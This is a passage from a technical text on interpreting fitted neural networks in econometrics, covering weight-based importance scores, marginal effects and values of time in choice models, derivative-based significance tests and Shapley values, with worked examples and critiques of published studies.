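| 6 | 3 | 48.9% | 32.0% | 29.9% |

In McInerney and Burke's results, the tests are useless with six hidden units and three effective inputs, but they work fine with four units and three effective inputs, and with six units and five. All three designs have fewer effective inputs than hidden units. McInerney and Burke conclude that the tests fail under that condition, but their results don't support such a sharp rule.

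They advise against a hidden layer larger than the input layer. This advice is sensible but too weak, because the design that fails has six inputs and six hidden units and so complies with it. The hidden layer should instead be compared with the number of inputs that have an effect, but that is what the analyst is trying to find out. Dropping inputs by BIC first would help, although p-values computed from the data used to select the inputs are then too small.

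The failure probably occurs because six units fed by three effective inputs nearly duplicate one another, which makes J nearly singular. In this design, without the penalty, the covariance matrix was positive definite, and so usable, in only 38% of samples of 500 and 34% of samples of 5,000. With the penalty, it was usable in about 98% of samples of either size, but the tests that went wrong all included the penalty.

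The formula for V shows that the penalty can make a standard error small even when the data contain almost no information about a direction. Suppose J is only 0.0001 in some direction. Without a penalty, the variance in that direction is 10,000 and the standard error is 100. With λ = 0.01, the variance is 0.0001/0.0201², or about 0.25, and the standard error is about 0.5. An analyst who uses the penalty should therefore also inspect J by itself, and simplify the network if J is singular or nearly so.

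In the sound designs, the joint test is also powerful. With two hidden units, five effective inputs and 500 observations, it detected one input's modest effect in 99.9% of samples, while a test of one of that input's weights detected it in 60%. Even the 60% looks too high, because the weight was −0.14 with a standard error of about 0.13, and a 5% test should detect such a weight only about one time in five.

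Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), however, simulated a network with two hidden units in *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators* and concluded that consistent estimates of its weights were unlikely, even if the number of units is known. They turned to the fitted function instead. McInerney and Burke found little bias in their sound designs, but only after reordering and flipping each fitted network's units to match the true ones. With real data the true units are unknown, so a normalisation rule has to set the order and signs instead.

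### Importance scores from the weights

Older software condenses the weights into one importance score per input. Garson proposed the best-known score in 1991. In its usual form, it divides the absolute size of each input weight by the total for that hidden unit and multiplies this share by the absolute size of the unit's output weight. It then adds up the results over the units and rescales the scores to sum to one. In the network 1 + 2 tanh(0.5x₁ − x₂) + 3 tanh(x₁), x₁ has a share of 1/3 in unit 1 and 1 in unit 2. Its total is 2 × 1/3 + 3 × 1 = 3.67, compared with 1.33 for x₂, so the scores are 73% and 27%.

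Garson's score has no sign, but R-bloggers' *Variable importance in neural networks* (2013) describes a modified version that keeps the sign. The alternative associated with Olden and Jackson (2002) multiplies each input weight by the unit's output weight and adds the signed products. This gives 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 4 for x₁ and 2 × (−1) = −2 for x₂. The software documentation on CRAN, the archive of R packages, also describes this method.

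These two numbers are the marginal effects at the point where both inputs are zero. In general, Olden and Jackson's score is the formula for the marginal effect without the factor G′, which measures how responsive each unit is at a given x. The score summarises the marginal effects well if the units are nearly linear over the data, but poorly if they act like on/off switches. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, found that this score ranked the inputs of simulated data more accurately than the other methods they tested.

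Neither score depends on the order or signs of the tanh units, but both can change even when the network's function does not. If a third unit splits 3 tanh(x₁) into 100 tanh(x₁) − 97 tanh(x₁), Garson's score for x₂ falls from 27% to 0.7%. Olden and Jackson's score does not change, because 100 − 97 is still 3. It does change if the extra unit is instead 5 tanh(x₂ + 20) and the output constant falls by 5. For x₂ between −3 and 3, this unit equals 5 to at least twelve decimal places, so the predictions stay the same, but the score for x₂ rises from −2 to +3. Weight decay makes such a unit unlikely, but it also makes the score depend partly on the penalty.

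Olden and Jackson also proposed a significance test. It repeatedly shuffles the outcomes among the observations, refits the network, and counts how often a score as large as the original appears. Shuffling breaks the link between the outcome and every input at once, so the test doesn't isolate the contribution of one input given the others. The joint Wald test can isolate that contribution, at least in a network small enough for the test to work.

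### Hidden units as switches between regimes

In some models the analyst gives the hidden unit its meaning before estimating anything. Smooth transition models, which *A Note on Threshold Principle, Artificial Neural Network Connections and Econometric Legacy* (2026) traces back to Chan and Tong in 1986, use a logistic unit to move between two linear regressions. With one lag, the model is

yₜ = (a₁ + b₁yₜ₋₁)(1 − G) + (a₂ + b₂yₜ₋₁)G + error,  G = 1/(1 + exp(−s(zₜ − c)))

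The analyst chooses the transition variable z. The threshold c is the value of z at which the two regimes have equal weight, and s is the speed of the transition. Suppose y is economic growth in percent, z is growth a year earlier, c = 0 and s = 4. Then G rises from 12% to 88% as z goes from −0.5 to 0.5. The coefficient b₁ describes how persistent growth is after a bad year, and b₂ describes how persistent it is after a good one. Both can be interpreted like ordinary regression coefficients.

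Requiring the speed s to be positive determines which regime is which. If there are several switches, putting their thresholds in ascending order removes the remaining ambiguity. The speed must not be zero, because the threshold would then drop out of the model (*Consistent Order Selection under Non-Identifiability and Dependence*, 2026).

Medeiros and Teräsvirta (2001), in *Statistical Methods for Modelling Neural Networks*, applied this reading to networks. They added hidden units to a linear autoregression and wrote each unit as βG(s(ω′x − c)), where s is positive and ω has length one and a positive first element. Each unit then shifts the level of y by β when ω′x crosses the threshold c. The data determine ω, so the analyst no longer has to choose the transition variable.

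The analyst chooses the number of units by a sequence of tests, starting from the linear model. The null hypothesis is that the next unit has speed zero. The analyst replaces this unit with the squares, cubes and cross-products of the inputs, whose coefficients are well defined under the null, and tests whether these terms help to explain the residuals. Adding units only until a test fails to reject the null avoids estimating a network with an unnecessary unit. Teräsvirta, Medeiros and Rech (2006) published the full method in *Building neural network models for time series*.

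Their 2001 example models the number of sunspots per year from 1700 to 1979, after a square-root transformation. The network has two hidden units. One switches on at the start of each upswing and off before the peak, and the other is on roughly when the series is above its mean. The second unit's shift is 2.44, with a standard error of 0.48, but its speed is 1,170, with a standard error of 8,450.

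At such a high speed, the whole transition takes place within a few thousandths of a unit of ω′x, where there are hardly any observations. A speed of 500 or 5,000 would fit about as well, which is why the standard error is so enormous. It does not mean that the unit is unnecessary, but the estimated speed shows only that the switch is abrupt.

The equation has two units, but that number is uncertain. The test for a third had a p-value of 0.019. Medeiros and Teräsvirta suggest starting at a 10% significance level and halving it at each step, which would put the third test at 2.5% and add another unit. Starting at 5% would put the third test at 1.25% and leave the network with two. Medeiros and Teräsvirta also warn that the reported standard errors are too small, because they are calculated as if the outcome of the earlier tests were certain.

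This network is less flexible than a general one because it has only two switches, which shift the level of the series but leave the coefficients on the lags unchanged. A smooth transition regression lets those coefficients change too, but only with the transition variable the analyst picks. The restrictions did not make the network's sunspot forecasts for 1980–2000 less accurate. One year ahead, its root mean squared error was 12.9 sunspots, compared with 18.9 for a linear autoregression and 15.0 for a network with ten hidden units. Eight years ahead, the errors were 25.1, 26.7 and 39.6, respectively.

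### An autoregression in the form of a network

At the far end are networks in which every weight translates into a familiar coefficient. Lucena, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Interpretable Autoregressive Estimation with Neural Network Backpropagation*, built one for the AR(p) model, which predicts a series from its last p values:

xₜ = α₁xₜ₋₁ + … + αₚxₜ₋ₚ + error

The network has p inputs, one output and no hidden layer. Its weights are converted into the α's in two steps, which keep the series stationary, meaning that shocks die out. Tanh first maps each weight to a number between −1 and 1. The Durbin–Levinson recursion, a standard time series formula, then takes these numbers as partial autocorrelations and turns them into coefficients. For p = 2, weights of 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.46 and 0.29 after tanh, and the coefficients are α₁ = 0.46 × (1 − 0.29) = 0.33 and α₂ = 0.29.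 Each set of stationary coefficients corresponds to exactly one set of weights, so the weights are identified.

Lucena and colleagues simulated 125,000 series of 1,000 observations each, with p from 1 to 5. They compared the network with R's standard routine for conditional maximum likelihood, which takes the first p observations as given. The network produced estimates for every series, but the likelihood routine failed on 68,769 (55%), and its failure rate rose from 25% for p = 1 to 78% for p = 5. Where both worked, their errors were almost identical, with a median difference in relative error of about 0.00001. The network was typically 12.6 times faster.

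The failures are probably not a weakness of maximum likelihood. With normal errors, conditional maximum likelihood for an AR(p) model is a linear regression of xₜ on its lags, which needs no iterative search unless one imposes stationarity. For p = 1, the failures begin at a coefficient of 0.7616, which equals tanh(1). Applying the inverse of tanh twice to a starting value would produce errors beyond exactly this point, because the first application would give a number above 1, for which the inverse does not exist. About 24% of coefficients drawn evenly between −1 and 1 are larger than 0.7616 in absolute value, which is close to the 25% failure rate. Lucena and colleagues instead blame a nearly flat likelihood close to the boundary of stationarity, but 0.7616 is not especially close to 1.

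The network has no hidden units and cannot represent nonlinearity. It is therefore an AR(p) model, and its α's are as easy to interpret as the coefficients of any autoregression. Training the network is just another way to compute them.

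## Computing marginal effects and elasticities from the fitted network

Most networks fitted to economic data are too large to interpret weight by weight, or have many sets of weights that fit equally well. Researchers can still compute their marginal effects, because a marginal effect depends only on the fitted function, not on which weights produce it.

### The derivative formula

Input j enters hidden unit h through the weighted sum aₕ = γₕ₀ + x′γₕ. A small increase in xⱼ changes this sum by γₕⱼ per unit. The activation function turns that into a change of G′(aₕ)γₕⱼ in the unit's output, and the output weight multiplies it by βₕ. Adding up over the hidden units gives

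∂f/∂xⱼ = Σₕ βₕ G′(aₕ) γₕⱼ

For tanh, G′(a) = 1 − tanh²(a). In the example f = 1 + 2 tanh(0.5x₁ − x₂) + 3 tanh(x₁), the marginal effect of x₁ is therefore

∂f/∂x₁ = 2 × 0.5 × [1 − tanh²(0.5x₁ − x₂)] + 3 × 1 × [1 − tanh²(x₁)]

At (0, 0) both brackets equal 1, so the effect is 1 + 3 = 4. At (1, 0) the brackets are 0.786 and 0.420, so the effect is 0.786 + 1.260, or about 2.05.

All eight sets of weights for this function give these two numbers. Flipping a unit's sign reverses both βₕ and γₕⱼ, so their product stays the same, and G′ has the same value at a and −a. Swapping the units only changes the order of the terms in the sum. Superfluous units do not distort the marginal effects either. The extra unit 5 tanh(x₂ + 20), which moved Olden and Jackson's score for x₂ from −2 to +3, is practically flat over the data, so the marginal effect of x₂ at (0, 0) remains −2.

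In a network with several hidden layers, the same chain of multiplications runs through every layer. Training software already computes derivatives with respect to the weights, and it can also return derivatives with respect to the inputs. Alternatively, one can move the input a little in both directions and calculate [f(x + h) − f(x − h)]/(2h). The software for *Generalized Kernel Regularized Least Squares* (2022), a different flexible regression method, does this with h equal to the square root of the computer's rounding precision (about 0.000000015 in double precision), scaled up for large inputs. Many networks run in single precision, where h has to be larger because adding so small a number to 1 changes nothing and the computed effect is exactly zero.

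If the analyst standardised the inputs before training, each derivative is per standard deviation of that input. Dividing it by the standard deviation converts it to a derivative per original unit.

### Summarising an effect that varies

A marginal effect that varies from point to point has to be summarised. The average marginal effect is the mean of the derivative over the sample, (1/n) Σᵢ ∂f(xᵢ)/∂xⱼ. The effect at the mean is the derivative when every input equals its sample average. The finite-change effect is the change in the prediction when xⱼ rises by a fixed amount h and the other inputs stay the same.

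Suppose the sample consists of three people with x₁ = −1, 0 and 1, all with x₂ = 0. Their marginal effects are 2.05, 4 and 2.05, so the average marginal effect is 2.70. The marginal effect at the mean is 4. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the prediction by 3.21, which the analyst could not have learned from either of the other two numbers.

The average marginal effect, the marginal effect at the mean and the finite change per unit of input all agree when the function is linear. The first two also agree when the slope changes linearly with the inputs, as in a regression with squares and products, but they generally differ in a network whose hidden units level off. The effect at the mean may also describe nobody in the sample. If a fifth of the sample smokes, for example, it is calculated with the smoking dummy set to 0.2, although everyone's actual value is 0 or 1. For a dummy variable, the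 sensible measure is the finite change from 0 to 1.

Econometricians mostly report the average marginal effect. For example, *Another Look at the Linear Probability Model and Nonlinear Index Models* (Chen, Martin and Wooldridge, 2025) judges models of yes-or-no outcomes by how well they recover average effects. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) objects to both the derivative and the average, because people read a derivative as the effect of a one-unit increase, which can be badly wrong when the function is curved, and because effects of opposite sign can cancel out in an average. If y = x² and x is symmetric around zero, the average marginal effect is zero although x determines y completely. The paper recommends computing the effects of finite changes and averaging them within groups, which a regression tree forms so that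 effects within each group are similar.

The advice on groups is sound. The case against derivatives is good when the question concerns a definite change, such as one more student per teacher, but elasticities and values of time are defined by derivatives. Finite changes can also extend beyond the range of the data. Scholbeck and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on values of x between −5 and 5, where the computed effects of adding 1 to x are erratic for any starting point above 4.

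### From utilities to the value of time

In a choice model, the network has one output per option. These outputs serve as the utilities Vₖ in the logit formula, which machine learning calls the softmax. The marginal effect of an input x on the probability of option k is then

∂Pₖ/∂x = Pₖ (∂Vₖ/∂x − Σⱼ Pⱼ ∂Vⱼ/∂x)

Multiplying the marginal effect ∂Pₖ/∂x by x/Pₖ gives the elasticity. If x enters only the utility of option k, the marginal effect reduces to Pₖ(1 − Pₖ) ∂Vₖ/∂x, which is the logit's marginal effect with the fixed β replaced by a varying slope. In an ordinary network, however, every input feeds into every utility, so the cost of driving can also shift the utility of the bus.

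The value of time is the ratio (∂Pₖ/∂time)/(∂Pₖ/∂cost). In a logit, the factor Pₖ(1 − Pₖ) cancels, which leaves β_time/β_cost. In an ordinary network, the data do not identify the derivatives of the utilities, so their ratio is not a reliable substitute. Suppose the utility of driving falls by 0.04 per minute and 0.10 per dollar, which implies $24 an hour. If the network also subtracts 0.02 per minute of driving time from the utility of every option, no choice probability changes, but the ratio of utility derivatives becomes 0.06/0.10, or $36 an hour. The ratio of probability derivatives stays at $24. With three or more options, even that ratio can depend on which option's probability the analyst differentiates, unless the network lets each option's time and cost affect only that option's utility.

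The ratio of the time and cost derivatives gives the value of a very small time saving. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, gives an example in which utility depends on the logarithm of cost, the trip costs 10, and the value of time is 0.2 a minute. Multiplying by 30 suggests that a traveller would pay 6 to save half an hour, but the extra cost that leaves utility unchanged is 8.2. With a network, the analyst can search numerically for the extra cost that offsets the saving. There may be no such amount, or several, if the fitted utility does not fall steadily with cost.

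The larger problem is the denominator. Suppose an extra minute lowers the probability of driving by 0.01:

| Change in probability per dollar | Value of time per hour |
|---|---|
| −0.020 | $30 |
| −0.005 | $120 |
| −0.001 | $600 |
| −0.0001 | $6,000 |
| 0 | undefined |
| +0.001 | −$600 |

An error of 0.002 in the cost derivative only moves the value in the first row to $27 or $33, but in the third row it can turn $600 into −$600. In a logit, which has one cost coefficient for the whole sample, this happens only if that coefficient is close to zero. A network estimates a separate cost derivative for each traveller, and some of these are likely to be close to zero.

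A few travellers with cost derivatives near zero can dominate the mean value of time. Take three people with a time derivative of −0.01 and cost derivatives of −0.02, −0.02 and −0.0001. Their values of time are $30, $30 and $6,000, with a mean of $2,020 and a median of $30. Dividing the average time derivative by the average cost derivative gives $45. This ratio gives more weight to people who respond more to cost, so it measures something different from the mean, but a single near-zero cost derivative cannot make it arbitrarily large. More data would not necessarily make the mean reliable because, as Hess notes, the mean may not exist when cost sensitivities come too close to zero.

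Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Graph Neural Networks*, found this pattern in London travel data. A logit estimated the value of time for car trips at £40 an hour. A network with a separate utility function for each option gave a mean of £98 and a median of £29, but only from the 14% of observations for which both derivatives were negative. The median looks plausible partly because the calculation leaves out the other 86%. Derivatives with the wrong sign also affect the results in *Designing Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Discrete Choice with Network Effects* (2025), where a general-purpose network's values of time range from −$70 to $80 an hour, compared with $15.75 from a logit.

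### One network, trained a hundred times

*Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis* (Wang, Wang and Zhao, 2018) is the most complete study of these calculations and the source of the nonsensical values of time mentioned earlier. It used a July 2017 survey in which 2,073 people in Singapore each faced seven hypothetical trips and could walk, take public transport, hail a ride, drive, or use an autonomous vehicle. The data had 25 explanatory variables and, after incomplete cases were dropped, 8,418 choices. The study used 5,050 of these choices for training and 1,684 for the final test.

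The researchers first tried 100 random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings that training does not estimate, such as the number of layers and the strength of the penalties. The combination that predicted best had five hidden layers. They then trained that network another 100 times on the same data, varying only the random elements of training, chiefly the starting weights.

From each network they computed choice probabilities, market shares, substitution between options and changes in welfare, all of which come from the function itself. Derivatives, elasticities and values of time come from its slopes. (They print the value of time with a minus sign in front of the ratio, which would make an ordinary value negative. The plain ratio is correct when both derivatives are negative.)

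The networks' predicted market shares were stable across trainings. On average they predicted that driving would account for 46.9% of trips, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and the true share was 44.5%. The logit predicted 68.6%. A logit with a constant for each option reproduces the shares in its estimation sample exactly, so a miss of 24 points on similar data suggests a problem in how this logit was estimated or how its shares were counted, rather than a weakness of logits in general.

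The individual curves were much less stable. In one network, the probability of driving fell from 96.6% to 7.8% as the cost rose from $7 to $9. In another, it rose steeply once the cost passed $25, where there were few observations. Yet the three networks that Wang and colleagues singled out predicted 60.2%, 59.5% and 58.6% of choices correctly. With 1,684 test cases, each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one curve to another.

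The elasticities varied just as much:

| Choice and input | Average elasticity | Standard deviation across trainings |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, walking time | −5.3 | 6.9 |
| Public transport, fare | −4.3 | 9.6 |
| Ride-hailing, time in vehicle | −5.9 | 9.4 |
| Driving, cost | −1.9 | 5.0 |
| Driving, time in vehicle | −3.2 | 7.4 |
| Walking, cost of ride-hailing | −2.4 | 7.6 |

All 14 elasticities of an option with respect to its own times and costs were negative on average, as they should be, but each had a standard deviation larger than the magnitude of its average. If the elasticities for driving cost are roughly normally distributed, about a third of the networks would imply that a higher cost makes people drive more.

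The median value of time from a single network was $26.8 an hour in the training data and $27.8 in the test data. A sizeable share of individuals had negative values, and the values varied widely across the 100 trainings. Wang and colleagues considered these estimates reasonable based on earlier studies and the average hourly wage, which implied a plausible range of about $6 to $70. However, they used the American wage for respondents who lived in Singapore, and a range that wide would also include many wrong values.

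### Three difficulties, and what averaging does about them

Wang and colleagues traced the instability to three causes, one of which is sensitivity to the hyperparameters. Some of the 100 randomly chosen settings gave flat curves, meaning no response to cost. Searching for settings that predict well removes most of the flat curves.

The next cause, which they call "model non-identification", is that training ends at different local minima. These minima are different functions with similar accuracy, so computing effects from the function instead of the weights does not help.

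The last cause is local irregularity. A single fitted curve can be extremely steep or slope the wrong way over a short range, because training optimizes the accuracy of the probabilities, not of their slopes. Suppose two fitted curves differ by 0.01 sin(100x), where x runs from 0 to 1. Their probabilities never differ by more than one percentage point, so they would fit almost any dataset about equally well, but their slopes can differ by as much as 1.

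The same example shows why averages over people are more reliable. If people are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average slope equals the total rise of the curve from one end to the other, and the wiggle changes that by only 0.005. Averaging over trainings also helps, because differences caused by the starting weights partly cancel. The average curve in the Singapore study fell smoothly, mostly between $5 and $20, and above $25 it rose only slightly. Wang and colleagues concluded that quantities averaged over trainings or over the sample are more reliable than those for one training or one person.

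To compute a value of time, the analyst should average the probability curves of all the training runs before taking the ratio of derivatives, because averaging the ratios brings back the extreme values.

An elasticity can still have the wrong sign after averaging over networks. In the average over all 100 networks, more expensive ride-hailing reduced walking, with an elasticity of −2.4. The standard error of that average is 0.76, so the wrong sign is unlikely to result from the choice of starting weights. *Deep neural networks for choice analysis* (Feng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also notes that demand curves can remain irregular after averaging. And since all 100 networks were trained on the same 5,050 choices, the spread between them does not measure sampling error and cannot serve as a confidence interval.

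### Estimating functions instead of parameters

A year later, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) made a general argument for this practice in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, a separate paper with the same main title. They wrote that interpretation should move from estimating parameters to estimating functions. A simple network can have tens of thousands of weights, too many to discuss one by one. Different weights can give the same choice probabilities, and what a network has learned is spread over whole layers, not stored in single units. But an accurate choice probability function yields the elasticities, values of time and market shares that economists want from the parameters.

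One proposed measure of interpretability is the average squared gap between the true and estimated choice probabilities. In the study that proposed it, networks beat a binary logit in most comparisons, except when the modeller already knew the correct utility function and the sample had fewer than about 10,000 observations. Computing the measure requires the true probabilities, so it can be used only in simulations. It also does not measure errors in the slopes, which determine the marginal effects. Adding 0.01 sin(100x) to the estimated probabilities increases the average squared gap by only 0.00005, but it can reverse the sign of a marginal effect and make the elasticities for individuals useless.

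The main reply concerns policy and rests on Han and colleagues' condition that a model should give credible disaggregated answers. A planner cannot learn from a good citywide average how a toll will affect low-income commuters. van Cranenburgh, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Choice modelling in the age of machine learning*, add that analysts can check a choice model's parameters because theory gives them a meaning. For example, the marginal utility of cost should be negative, and the value of time should be near the wage. Estimates that pass such checks, which are not possible with a network's weights, give an analyst some grounds to trust the model with an untried policy.

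Its derivatives do, however, and Wang and colleagues applied these two checks to theirs. Deriving economic quantities from the fitted function is the right approach, but it doesn't guarantee sensible values at points nobody has checked. A reasonable compromise is to compute effects for the groups the policy concerns, average them over each group's members and over many training runs, and report how much each group's average varies between runs. If the average changes sign, the network does not give a usable estimate of the effect for that group, even if it predicts well.

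### When a derivative is a causal effect

Even a perfectly estimated derivative describes how predictions differ between people with different values of an input. It equals the causal effect of changing that input only under the assumptions a regression would need. The most important is that, with the other inputs held fixed, variation in the input is unrelated to unobserved causes of the outcome.

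A flexible function does not make this more likely. In the California data, a network with class size as its only input would fit a curve to the same misleading comparison as the regression that leaves out English learners and subsidised lunches. Theory does not protect choice models from this problem, although van Cranenburgh and colleagues observe that choice modellers derive the direction of causation from behavioural theory, whereas machine learning usually finds only associations. If expensive trains are also more comfortable and comfort is missing from the data, a logit will understate the effect of fares just as a network will. The Singapore survey is less exposed to this problem because the researchers set the times and costs of the hypothetical trips themselves, although people may not travel as they say they would.

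Holding the other inputs fixed can also be the wrong comparison. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) notes that some mode choice models change one characteristic without adjusting the others that depend on it. If car ownership is an input, the derivative with respect to income omits the changes in mode choice that occur because people buy cars with the extra money.

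## Testing whether an input matters

A network's estimated marginal effect for an input is almost never exactly zero, even if the input is unrelated to the outcome, so an analyst needs a test to judge whether the input matters. In a network with a few hidden units, the analyst can use a joint Wald test on the input's weights. For larger networks, *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (Horel and Giesecke, 2019) develops a test that uses only the derivatives of the fitted function.

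### The average squared derivative

If an input has no effect on the expected outcome, the derivative of the true function f₀ with respect to that input is zero everywhere. The null hypothesis for input j is therefore

λⱼ = E[(∂f₀/∂xⱼ)²] = 0

Squaring the derivative prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling, as they did in the average marginal effect for y = x². For that function, the average squared derivative is 4E[x²], which is positive. In a linear model the derivative is βⱼ for every observation, so λⱼ = βⱼ² and the null hypothesis becomes βⱼ = 0, as in an ordinary t-test.

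The analyst fits one network with all the inputs, computes the derivative at each observation and averages the squares:

λ̂ⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ (∂f̂(xᵢ)/∂xⱼ)²

The test rejects the null hypothesis if λ̂ⱼ exceeds a critical value. It does not require retraining the network without the input. Like the marginal effects, λ̂ⱼ is the same for all equivalent sets of weights but can differ between local minima. For the three people whose marginal effects of x₁ were 2.05, 4 and 2.05, λ̂ⱼ is about 8.1.

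### Where the critical value comes from

Horel and Giesecke treat the network as a sieve estimator, which means that the number of hidden units grows with the sample. In their theory it can grow roughly with the square root of the sample size. The approximation error then vanishes in large samples, so the test concerns the true function and not just the best approximation with, say, ten units. But letting the network grow makes the estimator converge slowly. With eight inputs, halving the estimation error takes about 14 times as much data, compared with four times in a linear regression.

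When the null hypothesis is true, the fitted derivative consists entirely of estimation error. In large samples this error behaves like a random smooth function, which one can write as a sum of sine and cosine waves with random, normally distributed coefficients. The derivative of a wave is another wave, multiplied by a constant that is larger for faster waves. Squaring the sum and averaging it over the data removes the cross-products and leaves a weighted sum of squared normal variables. Each squared normal variable has a chi-square distribution, so the limit is a mixture of chi-squares. A linear model has one coefficient per input and therefore needs only one chi-square. (Strictly, the limit is this sum divided by a second one of the same kind, because the theory caps how rough the function can be.)

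No standard table lists critical values for such a mixture, so the analyst has to simulate them. One method draws the chi-squares directly. It requires a value for the cap on roughness, which Horel and Giesecke estimate by adding pure-noise inputs to the network and calculating their statistics. The other method generates 500 networks with random weights to represent the possible errors. It repeatedly selects one by a random draw that follows the theory and records its average squared derivative. Doubling the output weights of all 500 networks would quadruple the critical value, so the result depends on a scale the analyst has to choose.

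The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and bounded weights, fitted to independent observations. The inputs must have a continuous distribution, which excludes dummy variables such as smoking.

### Simulations with eight inputs

Horel and Giesecke simulated 100,000 observations from

Y = 8 + X₁² + X₂X₃ + cos(X₄) + exp(X₅X₆) + 0.1X₇ + error

with eight independent inputs, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. X₈ does not appear in the equation. They fitted a network with 25 hidden units, then repeated the test on 250 such datasets. The true values of λ in this table follow from the equation, and X₃ and X₆ behave like X₂ and X₅:

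| Input | True λ | Estimated λ | Linear t-test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.333 | 1.31 | 7% |
| X₂ | 0.333 | 0.332 | 7% |
| X₄ | 0.273 | 0.267 | 5% |
| X₅ | 0.487 | 0.480 | 10% |
| X₇ | 0.010 | 0.0101 | 100% |
| X₈ | 0 | 0.000004 | 4% |

The network test detected all seven relevant inputs in every dataset, whereas the t-test in a linear regression reliably detected only X₇, the one with a linear effect.

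The test did less well on X₈, where it wrongly rejected far too often or almost never, depending on the method of simulating critical values. At a nominal level of 5%, it rejected in 35% of datasets with the first method and in none with the second. Horel and Giesecke describe the second result as perfect size, but a correct 5% test would reject in about 12 of 250 datasets. When they made some of the inputs correlated, the second method rejected in 0.4% of datasets.

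Random error also accounts for only about 0.03% of the variance of Y in these data. Noise often dominates in economic data, so we can infer little from the high power here about the power to expect in economic applications.

### House prices in Merced County

Horel and Giesecke then applied the test to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, between 1970 and 2017. The outcome was the logarithm of the price. The network had 68 inputs, all scaled to a standard deviation of one, and 150 hidden units. The square root of the statistic gives a typical slope per standard deviation, which is easier to interpret:

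| Rank | Input | Statistic | Typical slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous sale price | 1.640 | 1.28 |
| 2 | Land area | 1.615 | 1.27 |
| 3 | Month of sale | 1.340 | 1.16 |
| 4 | Property tax | 0.383 | 0.62 |
| 5 | Previous mortgage | 0.104 | 0.32 |
| 10 | Floor area | 0.057 | 0.24 |

Of the 68 inputs, 64 were significant at the 5% level. The other four all measured changes in median prices. With so many observations, a significance test rules out hardly any inputs, so the ranking is more useful.

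Floor area ranks only tenth, but the ranking needs careful interpretation because the network also includes the tax and several assessed values, which already reflect the size of the house. The derivative measures the effect of extra floor area with those inputs held constant.

The month of sale is more puzzling. Horel and Giesecke attribute its influence to the spring selling season, but a slope of 1.16 per roughly three and a half months looks far too steep for that. The month takes only twelve values, so the data do not determine the slope between them. Squaring the slope also magnifies small irregularities in the fitted curve. The ripple 0.01 sin(100x) from the earlier example hardly affects the predictions, but its average squared slope is about 0.5, which would rank fourth in this table.

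### Deeper networks and stock returns

*Asset Pricing with Neural Networks* (Fallahgoul, Franstianto and Lin, 2023) extends the test to networks with several hidden layers. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, bounded weights and a smooth activation function such as tanh, so it doesn't cover ReLU. It also requires that the true function can be built by combining inputs two at a time, a mild restriction.

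Their simulations resemble financial data much more closely. In 100 simulated panels of 200 firms over 180 months, the networks explained less than 4% of the out-of-sample variation in returns. At the 5% level, the test detected the inputs that mattered in 69–82% of panels. It also flagged irrelevant inputs in 12–21% of panels when those inputs were built from the same firm characteristics as the relevant ones. For unrelated inputs, the median p-value was close to 1. A significant result may therefore mean only that an input is related to one that matters.

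The application uses monthly returns on US stocks from 1967 to 2019, with the first 20 years as training data. Fallahgoul and colleagues tested 78 firm characteristics and eight macroeconomic variables in networks with one to five hidden layers. The most influential characteristic was the stock's return over the previous month. It was the only one with a p-value below 5% in all five networks, and no characteristic was below 1% in all five. The next three most influential were the volatility of share turnover, share turnover and dollar trading volume, which all measure trading. None of the macroeconomic variables was significant at the 1% level.

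None of the 390 p-values for the characteristics exceeds 0.12, and most lie between 0.07 and 0.12. This is odd, because if a characteristic has no effect, its p-value should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The likely reason is how the test statistics are scaled. Fallahgoul and colleagues multiply them by a factor that ranges from 106 to 206 across the five networks, and their theory does not fully determine this factor. In the network with one hidden layer, a factor 50% larger would make nearly all 78 characteristics significant at the 5% level.

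The ranking does not depend on the factor, so it is more trustworthy than the conclusion that only a few characteristics matter. The theory also assumes independent observations, but stocks tend to rise and fall together within a month. An analyst using the test would benefit from adding several inputs of pure noise, retraining the network from different starting weights, and checking whether the real inputs have clearly larger statistics than the noise.

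### Shapley values

Another way to judge an input is attribution, which divides each prediction among the inputs. The most popular method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a network predicts annual medical charges from smoking and bmi:

| | Average bmi | High bmi |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | $8,000 | $9,000 |
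| Smoker | $20,000 | $40,000 |

The prediction for a smoker with a high bmi is $32,000 higher than for a non-smoker with an average bmi. How much of this difference is due to smoking depends on the order in which the inputs change. If smoking changes first, it adds $12,000, and bmi then adds $20,000. If bmi changes first, it adds $1,000, and smoking then adds $31,000. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two orders, which gives $21,500 for smoking and $10,500 for bmi. The Shapley values always add up to the full difference.

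With more inputs, the calculation averages over all possible orders. It needs a prediction for every subset of inputs, which means 1,024 subsets for ten inputs, so larger models require approximations. Researchers usually handle the inputs outside a subset by averaging predictions over a background sample instead of using one reference person, and the choice of background affects the results.

In a linear regression, an input's Shapley value is βₖ(xₖ − x̄ₖ), the coefficient times the input's distance from its average, whereas its marginal effect is the coefficient alone. With the class-size coefficient of −1.00, a district with two more students per teacher than average has a Shapley value of −2 points for class size, and an average district has zero. Shapley values are less sensitive than derivatives to local irregularities. The ripple 0.01 sin(100x) changes them by about 0.01.

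### Regressing the outcome on Shapley values

Shapley values alone have no p-values. Joseph (2019), in *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*, proposed to obtain them from a second regression. The analyst trains the network on one part of the sample, calculates the Shapley values φₖ for the other part, and estimates

yᵢ = φ₀ + Σₖ βₖ φₖ(xᵢ) + error

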